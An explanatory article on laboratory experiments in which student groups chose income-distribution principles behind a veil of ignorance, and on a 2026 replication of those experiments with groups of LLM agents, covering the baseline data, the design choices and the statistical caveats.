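# Do groups of AI agents judge fairness as people do? Replications of distributive-justice experiments

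## The question, the four fairness principles and what counts as a match

Distributive justice concerns how a society should divide income and other goods among its members. Philosophers have mostly approached the subject by argument, but since the 1980s researchers have also studied it in laboratory experiments with small groups. In the best-known design, five university students must agree on a rule for distributing income before any of them knows what their own income will be. After the vote, the experimenters randomly assign each student a place in the distribution and pay them real money accordingly. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe ninety-eight sessions of this design and its variants, which they and Polish colleagues ran at four universities in the United States, Canada and Poland.

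Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, gave the same task to groups of five AI agents, programs that run on large language models, and compared their choices with the students' results, the human baseline. Most groups of both kinds chose the same rule, though the agent groups did so more uniformly. The comparison matters in practice because some researchers want to use agents in place of human subjects, and some developers are building groups of agents that will allocate resources themselves. How useful the agreement is to these researchers and developers depends on what exactly one compares.

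### The veil of ignorance and two predictions

A student who knew she would draw the top income would have a reason to favour rules that benefit top earners. Without that knowledge, she has to consider every position because she might end up in any of them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare this to cutting a cake when someone else will choose the first piece, which gives the cutter good reason to cut evenly.

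The American philosopher John Rawls named the device the "veil of ignorance" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where it is a thought experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people behind his veil know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences, but not their own class, wealth, race, gender, talents or values, or even the history of their society. The laboratory veil hides only which income the students will draw, so they keep their memories, politics and tastes.

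Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi began with similar veils of ignorance but reached different conclusions about what people behind them would choose. Rawls's people cannot tell how likely they are to be poor, and their choice will fix the life prospects of themselves and their descendants. He thought a rational person in that position would choose the option with the best worst outcome, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Applied to income, this leads to his difference principle, under which economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Harsanyi instead gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone in the society. The chooser can then calculate expected utility by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Because every position is equally likely, this equals the society's average utility, so Harsanyi expected people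 to maximise the average. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argued that maximin would lead to absurd decisions.

*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that this dispute over rational choice goes back to different moral ideals, and that whether to allow probabilities behind the veil is itself a question of political philosophy. Harsanyi himself allowed in his notes that the equal chances could express a purely moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. An experimenter therefore cannot build a neutral veil. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students saw the probabilities in a practice example, but when they voted as a group they didn't know how many distributions were in play or what those distributions contained, which is closer to Rawls's veil.

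### The four principles and a worked example

The students' booklet set out four principles:

- The maximum-floor principle: choose the distribution whose lowest income is highest. This is the experiments' version of the difference principle.
- The maximum-average principle: choose the distribution with the highest average income. This stands in for Harsanyi's view.
- The floor-constraint principle: choose the highest average among the distributions that guarantee everyone a stated minimum.
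- The range-constraint principle: choose the highest average among the distributions in which the gap between richest and poorest is no greater than a stated limit.

Anyone who picks a constraint must also name its dollar amount. Rawls had considered and rejected both mixed principles. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected people to choose one of them, partly because a theoretical result by Roger Howe and John Roemer implied that moderately cautious people would agree on an income floor without restricting incomes above it.

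The booklet illustrated the principles with four possible societies. Each has five income classes, and the percentages give the share of the population in each class.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
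| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| Floor | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Gap between high and low (range) | $20,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 | $6,000 |

The average weights each income by the share of people who receive it. For distribution 1, the terms from the highest income to the lowest are $1,600, $2,700, $12,000, $3,250 and $1,200, which add up to $20,750. If the order of the shares were reversed, with 10 percent of people at the top and 5 percent at the bottom, the same incomes would average $23,850.

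The maximum-average principle selects distribution 1, and the maximum-floor principle selects distribution 4. A floor constraint of $13,000 rules out distribution 1, and distribution 3 has the highest average of the remaining three. A range constraint of $15,000 leaves only distributions 2 and 4, and distribution 2 has the higher average.

Two groups that both report "a floor constraint" may want quite different societies, because the result depends heavily on the dollar figure. With a floor of $12,000, every distribution qualifies, and the floor-constraint principle leads to distribution 1, as the maximum-average principle does. With a floor of $15,000, it leads to distribution 4, as the maximum-floor principle does.

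A compromise might appeal because moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 lowers the average by $900 and raises the floor by $2,000, while going on to distribution 4 lowers the average by another $1,800 and raises the floor by only $1,000. Distribution 2 has both a lower average and a lower floor than distribution 3, so no floor constraint can select it, and only someone who objects to the gap between rich and poor as such has a reason to choose it.

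These choices may not show which thinker a group agrees with, because Harsanyi's theory concerns utility, and an extra dollar is usually worth less to someone who already has many. If a fairly cautious person's utility is minus one divided by income, a common way to model risk aversion, distribution 3 has the highest expected utility of the four. A group that picks it over distribution 1 rejects the maximum-average principle, but its members may still be reasoning as Harsanyi said they would.

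### LLM agents, personas and temperature

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing. An LLM agent is such a model with a role, a memory and a task, and it acts by producing text. In the fairness experiment, that text is a ranking of the principles, a contribution to the discussion or a vote. Software gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then passes on its reply.

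An agent's instructions include a persona, which describes the character the agent should adopt. Deck and colleagues told their agents to behave like college students, to approximate the people in the original sessions. The same persona can be written in English, Mandarin or Spanish.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature *T* above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if the model gives "floor" 80 percent and "average" 20 percent, the probabilities become about 94 and 6 percent at a temperature of 0.5, and about 72 and 28 percent at 1.5. At zero the software always takes the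 most likely candidate.

Deck and colleagues point out that human experiments have no equivalent of the temperature setting. Students disagree because they have led different lives. Raising the temperature makes a single model's answers vary more, but this need not produce the same disagreements.

An agent group is several LLM agents that discuss and vote under fixed rules. Unlike a group of five students, who are always separate people, the agents can all run on the same underlying model. They then differ only in their names, personas and memories, and in the random sampling of their outputs.

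### Judgments, predictions and group norms

Asking which rule is fair calls for a normative judgment, while asking which rule most students would choose calls for a prediction. A person can answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent. For example, a follower of Rawls might believe that the maximum-floor principle is the fair one and still reasonably predict that a group of undergraduates will choose another.

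The booklet asked the students for the first kind of answer by presenting each principle as a view about "the most just distribution of income". In one variant, however, Frohlich and Oppenheimer removed every mention of justice to see whether the wording was influencing people's answers. The two kinds of answer are harder to tell apart with LLM agents. An agent told to behave like a college student might produce "everyone deserves a guaranteed minimum" as a verdict on fairness or as a guess at what a college student would say. Counting votes cannot distinguish the two, because the words are the same in both cases.

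The difference matters because Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted their experiment to do more than record opinions. They argued that if real people come close to impartial conditions and unanimously accept a principle, the principle has a claim to be a valid principle of justice. The impartiality comes from the stakes, since each student might have to live, in a small way, with the lowest income. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conceded that these stakes were tiny compared with Rawls's, at one dollar for every $10,000 of income in the practice rounds. For the agents, Deck and colleagues replaced the money with a bank balance that exists only as a number in the instructions. Accurately predicting the students' vote would be a real achievement for a language model, but it would not be a second, independent endorsement of the principle.

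A comparison also has to separate individual rankings from group choices. The students ranked the four principles privately several times and voted as a group once, and the group's choice counted only if it was unanimous. If they failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. In a group of five, for example, three members might rank the floor-constraint principle first and two the maximum-average principle. The two might then agree to the floor constraint, either because they are persuaded or because they prefer their second choice to a random distribution. The floor constraint would receive 100 percent of the vote, although only 60 percent of the members had ranked it first beforehand. Comparing agents' private rankings with students' group votes would mix up these two measures.

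### Modal, distributional and response match

Even when agents and people answer comparable questions, "the agents agree with people" can mean three things. The weakest is a modal match, in which agents and people most often give the same answer. A distributional match requires each answer, including the minority ones, to be about as common among agents as among people. A response match requires the answers of both populations to shift in the same direction and by a similar amount when the experimenter changes the conditions.

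An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 100 human groups and 100 agent groups choose a principle under ordinary conditions, another 100 of each choose when the lowest incomes are much lower, and every group reaches agreement.

| Groups choosing | People, ordinary | People, harsher | Agents, ordinary | Agents, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum floor | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum average | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
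| Floor constraint | 60 | 50 | 95 | 95 |
| Range constraint | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The modal match holds in both conditions because the floor-constraint principle always comes first. The distributional match fails because, under ordinary conditions, 35 of the 100 agent groups would have to change their answer for the columns to agree, and two of the views found among the human groups are missing from the agent groups. The response match also fails, since harsher poverty moves 20 human groups to the maximum-floor principle but leaves the agents' choices unchanged. These agents could therefore have been relied on to show which rule would win, but they would have given false answers about how many groups would dissent and how harsher poverty affects people's choices.

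"About equally common" must allow for chance. The basic version of the original experiment had 34 groups. If 60 percent of all possible student groups favoured a rule, a sample of that size could easily show between about 44 and 76 percent. Two samples of people would not match perfectly either, so a modest gap between agents and people is weak evidence of a real difference.

A close distributional match under one set of conditions does not guarantee a response match. A model that had learned the published percentages and reproduced them whatever the experimenter changed would have a perfect distributional match but no response match. Agents can also show a response match without a distributional one, if they start from a different mix of answers but shift as people do when the conditions change. Those agents would be more useful to a researcher who hopes to try out a new experiment on agents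 before running it with people.

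## What people chose in the original experiments and their replications

About four in five groups of students in the human experiments chose a floor constraint, and this is how the results are usually summarized. But those groups disagreed widely about how high the floor should be, a few others never agreed on anything, and the groups that serve as the human baseline for agents are an odd mixture. The details of the procedure also matter, because anyone who repeats the experiment with agents must copy, replace or omit each step.

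### The procedure

Frohlich and Oppenheimer recruited students from university classrooms, five to a session, and sat each at a separate desk with a copy of the booklet. The students worked alone for the first part of the session. They read short descriptions of the four principles, ranked the principles from most to least preferred, and marked on a five-point scale how sure they were of the ranking. They then worked through the example with the four societies and took a test on which of several new income distributions each principle would select. Anyone who failed had to try a second version, and nobody could go on without passing. The students then ranked the principles again.

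Each student then made four choices for money. Each time, she saw four distributions with their average incomes, but not the share of people in each class, and picked a principle, which selected one of the distributions. She then drew a slip of paper from a bag. It showed her income class, her payment, and what she would have earned under the other principles. In one of the four situations, the maximum-average principle selected a distribution with an average income of $26,000 and a floor of $6,000, and the maximum-floor principle selected one with an average of $19,000 and a floor of $13,000. A student who chose the maximum average and drew the lowest class earned 60 cents, and her slip showed that she would have earned $1.30 under the maximum floor. After the four draws, each student ranked the principles a third time.

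In the second part, the five students chose a principle together. The booklet warned them that the stakes were now much higher and that the distributions might be very different from the earlier ones. They had to talk for at least five minutes and could continue as long as they liked, within reason. They could also propose their own principles, if these named no individuals and would always select some distribution. The second condition ruled out strict equality, because the experimenters' set might not contain an equal distribution.

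All five students had to agree to end the discussion, first aloud and then by secret ballot. They then voted on the principles two at a time, again in secret. A principle won only if all five preferred it to every alternative. If none won, any member could reopen the discussion. When a group gave up, the experimenters drew a distribution at random from the full set.

A group that failed to agree therefore lost only the assurance that its payments would fit a principle its members had chosen. Frohlich and Oppenheimer were surprised that so small an incentive was enough. The session ended with a questionnaire about the students' backgrounds and political attitudes, and a fourth ranking.

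### The variants

Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed several features of this design to see whether the result depended on them. In the high-stakes version, they lowered the floors and raised the top incomes in the four individual choices, so that poverty looked worse. In the loss version, they credited each student with $40 before the group vote and told the group that the principle it chose would determine the deductions. The possible final payments stayed the same, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people respond more strongly to losses than to gains. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected both changes to push groups towards the maximum-floor principle. Some groups faced both changes at once.

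Frohlich and Oppenheimer used the version that did not mention justice for six groups in Maryland. They presented it as an experiment about committees dividing money and used the word "rules" instead of "principles".

In the production version, the students also had to work after choosing a principle. They corrected spelling mistakes in difficult passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, earning 25 cents for each of the first four errors they found, $1.50 for each of the next four and $3 for each one after that. The experimenters then taxed and redistributed the earnings to fit the group's principle, and repeated the exercise twice. Under the maximum-average principle there were no taxes. When they voted, the students knew they would have to perform a task but not what it was, so they couldn't tell whether they would be good at it.

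Thirteen of the production groups needed unanimity and five decided by majority. The experimenters imposed a floor of $9,900 on ten more, without discussion or a vote. This is why the project had 98 sessions but only 88 groups that tried to choose a principle.

### What the groups chose

| Version | Groups | Floor constraint | Maximum average | Range constraint | Maximum floor | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
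| Basic | 34 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Losses | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High stakes | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High stakes and losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Production | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 81 groups that agreed on a principle, 63 (78 percent) chose the floor constraint. Ten chose the maximum average and only one chose the maximum floor. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had already reported the same preference in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, and none of the variants overturned it. About 57 percent of the students ranked the floor constraint first before the groups met, and more came to favor it through discussion.

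The production figure is slightly high because three of the 15 groups combined their floor with a range constraint. Majority rule seems to have made no difference, since four of the five groups that used it chose a floor, but five groups are too few to show much.

No group chose the maximum floor under harsher poverty or the threat of losses, although Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected both conditions to favor it. If anything, losses pushed groups toward the maximum average, which five of the 16 groups in the loss version chose, while all 14 North American groups in the basic version chose the floor constraint. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so one such gap is unsurprising among this many versions. Two of the six groups whose booklet left out justice also chose the maximum average, and the same caution applies to that result. Most of the variants had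 fewer than ten groups, so these comparisons are a weak guide to whether agents respond to new conditions as people do.

### How high the floor was

The groups agreed much less about the dollar amount of the floor. At the three North American sites, the average floor ranged from $10,269 in Manitoba to $11,272 in Florida, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer took as a rough poverty level. The nine Polish groups that chose a floor set it at $19,733 on average, which was also much higher relative to hardship in Poland. Individual groups set floors as low as $2,000 and as high as $24,000.

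In the booklet's example, a floor of $11,000 excludes none of the four societies, so the typical North American group would have received the one with the highest average. None of the four has a floor as high as $19,733. In that case, the booklet's rules assigned the group the distribution with the highest floor, so the typical Polish group would have received the one at the opposite end of the table, which the maximum-floor principle also selects.

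The example exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A floor of $11,000 rules out the society with the highest average in three of the four paid situations. In all four, however, the Polish figure gives the same result as the maximum-floor principle. The Polish groups chose a different principle from Rawls's, but they set their floors so high that they might often have ended up with the society required by his principle.

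In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's analysis, an index of how strongly a group's members supported income redistribution in general accounts for 44 percent of the variation in floors, and adding the location raises this to 57 percent. The version of the experiment made no significant difference. They conclude that the principle came from impartial reasoning and the dollar figure from bargaining between people with different values. That may be right, but the distinction is convenient for them, because the dollar figure decides how much the poor receive and is the part of the choice that the students' politics predicted best.

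### The reasons students gave, and who they were

In the recorded discussions, most members of nearly every group wanted to keep people from falling below some minimum. They talked about hunger, housing, crime, and giving the poor a chance to get out of poverty. One student thought crime would raise everybody's insurance and health costs. Many groups also worried that a generous floor would discourage work, and one student predicted that with a floor of $18,000 people would not bother to get a degree. In another group, one student argued that a civilised society should be able to support at least 10 percent of its members, and another suggested 2 percent.

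Few students favored a range constraint, because it limited what anyone could earn. One objected that "that's going to keep us low". The floor constraint addressed both of the students' concerns, and several described it as protection at the bottom with no limit at the top.

Some of these reasons don't fit the experiment. Except in the production version, the students drew their incomes by lot in the group round instead of working for them, so a high floor could not have made anyone lazy. Some of the remarks about effort probably come from production groups, but there were only 18 of those, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that many groups discussed incentives. The booklet had told the students to think of the dollar figures as annual family incomes in a democratic society, and they seem to have argued about a country like their own at least as much as about how to divide the experimenters'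 money.

The students' backgrounds only weakly predicted what they chose. The Polish students were about two years older than the North Americans, supported redistribution more strongly and were much less likely to say they had come for the money. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that, of the differences in background, only support for redistribution helped predict which principle a group would choose, and it helped only a little. Among individuals, background explained about 3 percent of the variation in initial support for the floor constraint and slightly more for the maximum average. Political attitudes were somewhat more closely related to support for the maximum average. Students who favoured redistribution tended to support that principle less and Republicans tended to support it more, but these correlations were also modest, at 0.3 or below.

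Frohlich and Oppenheimer take the weak effect of background as a sign that the veil of ignorance worked, and they rest part of their ethical case on it. However, the test is not very demanding, because about four in five groups made the same choice, which leaves little variation for a statistical model to explain. Averaging the backgrounds of five people removes more variation. The participants also came from three countries but were all university students.

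### The Polish failures and the 34-group baseline

Deck and colleagues compare their agents with the 34 human groups that did the basic version. Seven of these groups, all Polish, were the only ones in any version that failed to agree.

The Polish sessions differed from the others by mistake. The experimenters there asked each group to stop talking and vote after five minutes, and ended the session at the first impasse. In North America five minutes was the minimum, and a divided group could go back to talking. Discussions in the project lasted about 25 minutes on average, so the Polish groups had perhaps a fifth of the usual time.

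The rest of the 34 can be worked out from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's figures. Their comparison of the two regions under the basic version lists 14 North American groups, which all chose the floor constraint, and 12 Polish groups. Nine of the Polish groups chose the floor constraint, two a range constraint and one the maximum average. Adding the seven failures gives 33. The missing group must be the only one in the whole project that chose the maximum floor. It was almost certainly also Polish. The Polish team ran only the basic version, and some of the questionnaire results cover 99 Polish students, so there must have been a twentieth group, since 19 groups of five make only 95.

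| Basic version | North America | Poland | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Range constraint | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum average | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum floor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Groups | 14 | 20 | 34 |

The rate at which human groups chose the floor constraint depends on which groups are counted. It was chosen by 68 percent of all 34 groups, 85 percent of the 27 that agreed, and 100 percent of the North American groups. If 95 percent of agent groups chose it, they would look far too uniform compared with the first figure and about right compared with the last.

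None of the three is a reliable estimate of what students in general would do. The first counts an experimenter's mistake as human disagreement. The last comes from only 14 groups, and if one group in six preferred something else, a sample of 14 would still all choose the floor constraint about 8 percent of the time. Across all the versions, 54 of the 68 North American groups (79 percent) chose the floor constraint, which suggests that the perfect score in the basic version was partly luck.

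In the baseline, all the groups that chose a principle other than the floor constraint, or failed to agree, were Polish. Frohlich and Oppenheimer call the difference between the two regions statistically insignificant, but their comparison leaves out the maximum-floor group. With that group included, nine of the 13 Polish groups that agreed chose the floor constraint, against all 14 in North America, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The cause could be Polish politics at the end of communist rule, or the five-minute limit, which left groups less time to persuade members to accept the majority view. The data can't separate the two because all of the Polish groups and none of the North American ones had the limit.

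Frohlich and Oppenheimer also write that all 76 groups without a time limit reached unanimity. But 76 is the 83 groups that needed unanimity minus the seven that failed to reach it, so it must include the 13 Polish groups that agreed despite a time limit. A fairer count is that all 63 North American groups and 13 of the 20 Polish groups agreed.

### Later group experiments

In their own paper, *Principles of Distributive Justice*, the Polish researchers Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) report that most groups agreed on the floor constraint, and that students' individual rankings placed it highest and Rawls's principle lowest. Frohlich and Oppenheimer used the same team's data in their book, so the paper should not count as confirmation beyond the 98 sessions.

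Bond and Park used the design with new groups in Korea and the United States in the early 1990s, and Jackson and Hill published another group experiment in 1995. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang review these and several other veil-of-ignorance experiments and conclude that overall they did not support the difference principle. This finding is narrower than the original one, because a group can reject the difference principle without choosing a floor constraint.

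*The Deliberative Justice Project*, the largest of the later studies, used the production version. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker brought together 470 people in 94 groups at a small university in the northeastern United States and a large one in the west. They recruited from the surrounding communities as well as the campuses, so the groups were no longer made up only of students. Participants were aged 18 to 78, with an average age of 28.

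The researchers wanted to know how the number of women in a group affects its discussions. They varied this number from zero to five, and rolled a die before each session to decide whether the group would need unanimity or a majority. The rest of the procedure is familiar, with a quiz on the principles, an open discussion that lasted just over 25 minutes on average, a secret vote and then three rounds of correcting spelling mistakes for pay. Each group had at most four rounds of voting to reach a decision.

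Individually, the participants gave the floor constraint an average rank of 1.59, where 1 is first place and 4 is last. So the preference held in a later generation and across a wider range of ages. However, the ranking question relabelled the maximum-average principle as "No Taxes or Redistribution". That label accurately describes how the production version works, but it sounds much more like a political slogan, so some people may have ranked the wording rather than the principle.

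### Risk aversion as a rival explanation

A student who votes for an income floor may be concerned about the people who will end up at the bottom, or may want to protect herself in case she is one of them. Her vote is the same in both cases, which matters when comparing people with agents. Agents could choose the same rule as people even though only the people had income of their own to protect.

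The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, thought that insurance explained the appeal of a floor very well. People insure their houses because losing one without the money to replace it would be a calamity, but they don't give up every other advantage to improve the worst case, as maximin would require. On this view, people choose a floor constraint because they are moderately cautious.

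Both motives appear in the discussions. One student liked the floor constraint because "you're not going to walk away empty". In a group that chose the maximum average, another student distinguished between the two motives. This student said they favoured the highest average when looking down on society like "some kind of god", but would have put a range constraint first if choosing as an individual with a payment at stake. The group agreed to the highest average, though one member remarked, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

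Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to measure students' caution by asking what they would pay for a lottery ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning $50, and what price they would accept to sell one with a one-in-three chance. The tickets are worth $12.50 and about $16.70 on average, so a cautious person should name lower prices. The answers had little connection with how high a floor a group chose. This is some evidence against the insurance account, but two questions about imaginary tickets are a crude measure of caution.

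A better way to separate the motives is to remove personal risk. Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Doing Rawls Justice*, asked 667 undergraduates in Texas to advise an imaginary society they did not belong to, so their answers could not affect their own income. Each student rated nine income distributions from 0 to 10. Average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth.

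The students still cared about how the society shared its income. When they had to trade equality against average income, they leaned slightly towards equality overall. A "considerable minority", which Teng and colleagues put at 20 percent, rated the distributions as a follower of maximin would, so caution cannot be the only reason people care about the bottom of the distribution. The gap between this 20 percent and the one group in 81 that chose the maximum floor does not show that people become more Rawlsian once they are safe. Michelbach and colleagues studied individuals who rated distributions without discussing them, while the groups had to vote unanimously, which a view held by one person in five will rarely achieve.

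Their results also make it harder to speak of a single human answer. Women favoured equality more than men did. White students accepted more inequality when the instructions attributed most of people's income to effort and ability, while minority students' answers hardly changed.

In Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's 2010 experiment, as Teng and colleagues describe it, both motives could influence the choice. Each participant divided money between two people before knowing which of the two she would be. She could give one person 240 units and the other nothing. Every 20 units she took from the richer person added only 10 to the poorer one, until both had 80. Full equality therefore reduced the average payment from 120 to 80. Only 13.7 percent of the participants chose the equal split, which maximin requires.

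Moving from the highest average to the highest floor costs a third of average income here, compared with about 13 percent in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's booklet. The larger sacrifice means that ordinary caution doesn't lead all the way to equality. A fairly cautious person whose utility is minus one divided by income would stop one step short, at 100 and 70. Someone who chooses 80 and 80 is either more cautious than that or cares about equality for its own sake.

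Teng and colleagues kept this task but made being poor a greater disadvantage. After dividing the money, participants had two minutes to drag sliders to their exact midpoints, earning 30 units for each slider. This is much easier when a number shows the slider's position. In the strictest condition, only participants who had received at least 75 units in the division could see the number. It stood for what Rawls called primary goods, the things people need whatever their plans in life. Only the equal split let both people see the number.

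Under the strict condition, most participants chose the equal split. When the researchers made losing primary goods less severe, more than a third still followed the difference principle. Teng and colleagues regard this as support for Rawls, who had argued from the severity of the loss and not from an unusual fear of risk. But a selfish person with no fear of risk could also have chosen the equal split under the strict condition. It gives her 40 fewer units on average than the most unequal split, but she is certain to see the number instead of having an even chance. If seeing it lets her finish three more sliders, it is worth 90 units, so the added certainty is worth 45, more than the 40 she gives up.

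The choice of an equal split in that condition is therefore poor evidence of a concern for fairness. It does show that people's support for the worst-off position depends on how much a person loses by being there, and can rise above the low level found in the student groups. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's high-stakes version may have put too little money at risk to reveal this, since each choice risked at most a few dollars.

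## How the experiment is rebuilt for AI agents

Researchers who repeat the experiment with AI agents have to decide whether each agent will remember the start of the session and how it will know when to speak. Those who repeated it with new students in Korea and the United States did not have to make these decisions. A language model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next unless software stores it and sends it back, and five agents cannot read each other's faces to see that the group is ready to vote. Such design decisions affect the agents' choices.

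### Direct and conceptual replication

In a direct replication, researchers change as little as possible to check whether the original finding was real. In a conceptual replication, they test the same hypothesis with different methods, materials or participants to see how widely the finding holds.

A direct replication would give the original booklet to 34 new groups of students in Maryland and Warsaw. If most of those groups chose the maximum average, the original result would be in doubt. Agents cannot provide that check, because even if every agent group chose the maximum average, nobody would conclude that the students' votes had been a fluke. Deck and colleagues therefore treat agent experiments as boundary tests of whether a finding holds in a radically different kind of group. They consider a result that differs from the human one informative rather than a failure.

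A difference between agents and people is informative only if one can tell what caused it. If agent groups reach agreement more often than student groups do, the models may be more agreeable than people, or the software may have prompted them to vote after every round or given all five agents the same character to play. A match is no easier to interpret, because the set-up may have left the agents little else to choose. Deck and colleagues criticize earlier replications with language models for mostly treating such decisions as technical details and rarely documenting them systematically.

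### The NormCoRe method

Deck and colleagues presented a method called NormCoRe (Normative Common Ground Replication) at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Montreal. They compare rebuilding an experiment to translating a text, and they sort the decisions involved into four layers. The human side of the scheme follows the definitions in the US federal rules for research on human subjects.

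| Layer | Human experiment | Agent experiment | Decisions in the fairness experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | A living person | A foundation model | Which models to use, how many groups to run |
| Ontological | A research subject | An agent | Persona, memory, language, temperature |
| Interactional | A group | A multi-agent system | Turn-taking, number of rounds |
| Interventional | The experimental procedure | A workflow run by software | Instructions, payments, voting |

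A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. The split between the first two layers makes more sense for agents than for people, because one model can run as thousands of agents with different personas and memories. For people, the split looks artificial because the living person and the research subject are the same student.

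Within each layer, a translation can be literal or explicit. A literal translation keeps a feature of the original experiment unchanged. For instance, Deck and colleagues gave their agents the same income tables the students had received, as text. An explicit translation, which they call "explicitation", spells out something the human experiment left unsaid, such as a rule for taking turns in conversation, which agents need but students don't.

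The method has four steps. Researchers first identify what the original experiment measured and which parts of the design measured it. Second, they choose a counterpart for each part. Third, they state whether each translation is literal or explicit and why they chose it. Fourth, they vary the choices to see whether the results change. The aim is to explain where agents and people differ, not to make the agents behave like people.

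For the fairness experiment, Deck and colleagues list 27 decisions with a reason for each. They class only three as literal: the income tables, the switch from a laboratory to a computing environment, and the switch from students to agents. Calling the last change literal is strange, because the method starts from the premise that people and agents are fundamentally different. The label for the other 24 decisions is too broad. It fits the rule for taking turns, which spells out something implicit in the human experiment, but it is also applied to the removal of the comprehension test, which doesn't spell out anything. The labels alone therefore don't show which parts of the human experiment were removed.

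The layers have a similar weakness. Deck and colleagues place turn-taking in the interactional layer but speaking order in the interventional one, although both are part of the same discussion rule. If changing that rule altered the agents' votes, it would be hard to tell which layer had caused the difference.

Outside the four layers, Deck and colleagues also allow for the influence of the experimenter, whose cues and timing can affect people in unplanned ways. For example, they describe the human discussions as unlimited in time, as the booklet promised, but most of the 34 baseline groups were Polish and had to vote after five minutes. They also describe the human sessions as mainly in English, and none of their agents used Polish. An agent version that carefully follows the written procedure can therefore still differ from what happened in the human sessions.

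### One agent group from start to finish

Before each task, the software sends the agent its name, student persona, bank balance and stored memory, along with the current phase of the experiment. It then sends the task separately. The background has to be repeated every time because an agent, unlike a student, doesn't otherwise have information about who it is, how much it has won or what it read earlier.

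The agent first works alone, completing the same reading, rankings and four individual choices as the students. After each choice, the software randomly assigns an income class, adds the payment to the balance and shows what the other principles would have paid. The agent decides what to keep in its memory, which has a character limit. It might keep its reasons for preferring a principle and drop the figures, or do the reverse, and it no longer has the dropped information when the group meets.

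In the group phase, the software adds the names of the other four agents and a record of the discussion, which also has a maximum length. The agents speak one at a time, and each gets the same number of turns. The software randomises the speaking order within constraints, so that no agent always speaks first or last. If a statement is too short, the software asks for another. Once per round, it also asks each agent to assess the situation privately, which Deck and colleagues include as a substitute for the silent thinking people do while others talk.

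The agents are asked in every round whether to start voting, whereas students could sense when a discussion was over. A further step confirms that the group is ready. The agents then vote in a two-stage secret ballot, and the software checks that the entries are valid. By default, the discussion can last up to ten rounds, so five agents can make at most 50 statements. This gives them more room for discussion than the Polish groups had in five minutes, so a lower rate of disagreement among agents would be weak evidence that they are more inclined to agree.

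To reproduce the higher stakes of the group round, Deck and colleagues reuse the original distributions and multiply them by a random factor between two and six. This raises every income in proportion, but a floor constraint set in dollars stays the same. If the software doubled the incomes in the booklet's example, the lowest incomes in the four distributions would range from $24,000 to $30,000. A floor constraint of $13,000 would then exclude none of them, and the group would receive distribution 1 instead of distribution 3. As long as the agents see the new incomes only after the vote, the multiplication cannot affect which principle they choose, but it can change which distribution that principle selects.

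### Models, groups and temperatures

For the main comparison with people, Deck and colleagues ran 33 agent groups using three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). They chose 33 because it is close to the 34 human groups and divisible by three. They also ran 33 groups using three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni) and 33 using three other American models (gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast). To compare languages, they ran 34 groups each in English, Mandarin and Spanish, for a total of 201 agent groups across all the runs.

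They kept each sample small so that the ease of running software would not make the human and agent sides unequal. This seems a poor choice. If 80 percent of all possible agent groups favoured a principle, a sample of 33 could easily show anything from about 66 to 94 percent, while a sample of 1,000 would usually come within three points. A larger agent sample would not make the human figures more precise, but it would remove most of the chance variation in the agent figures.

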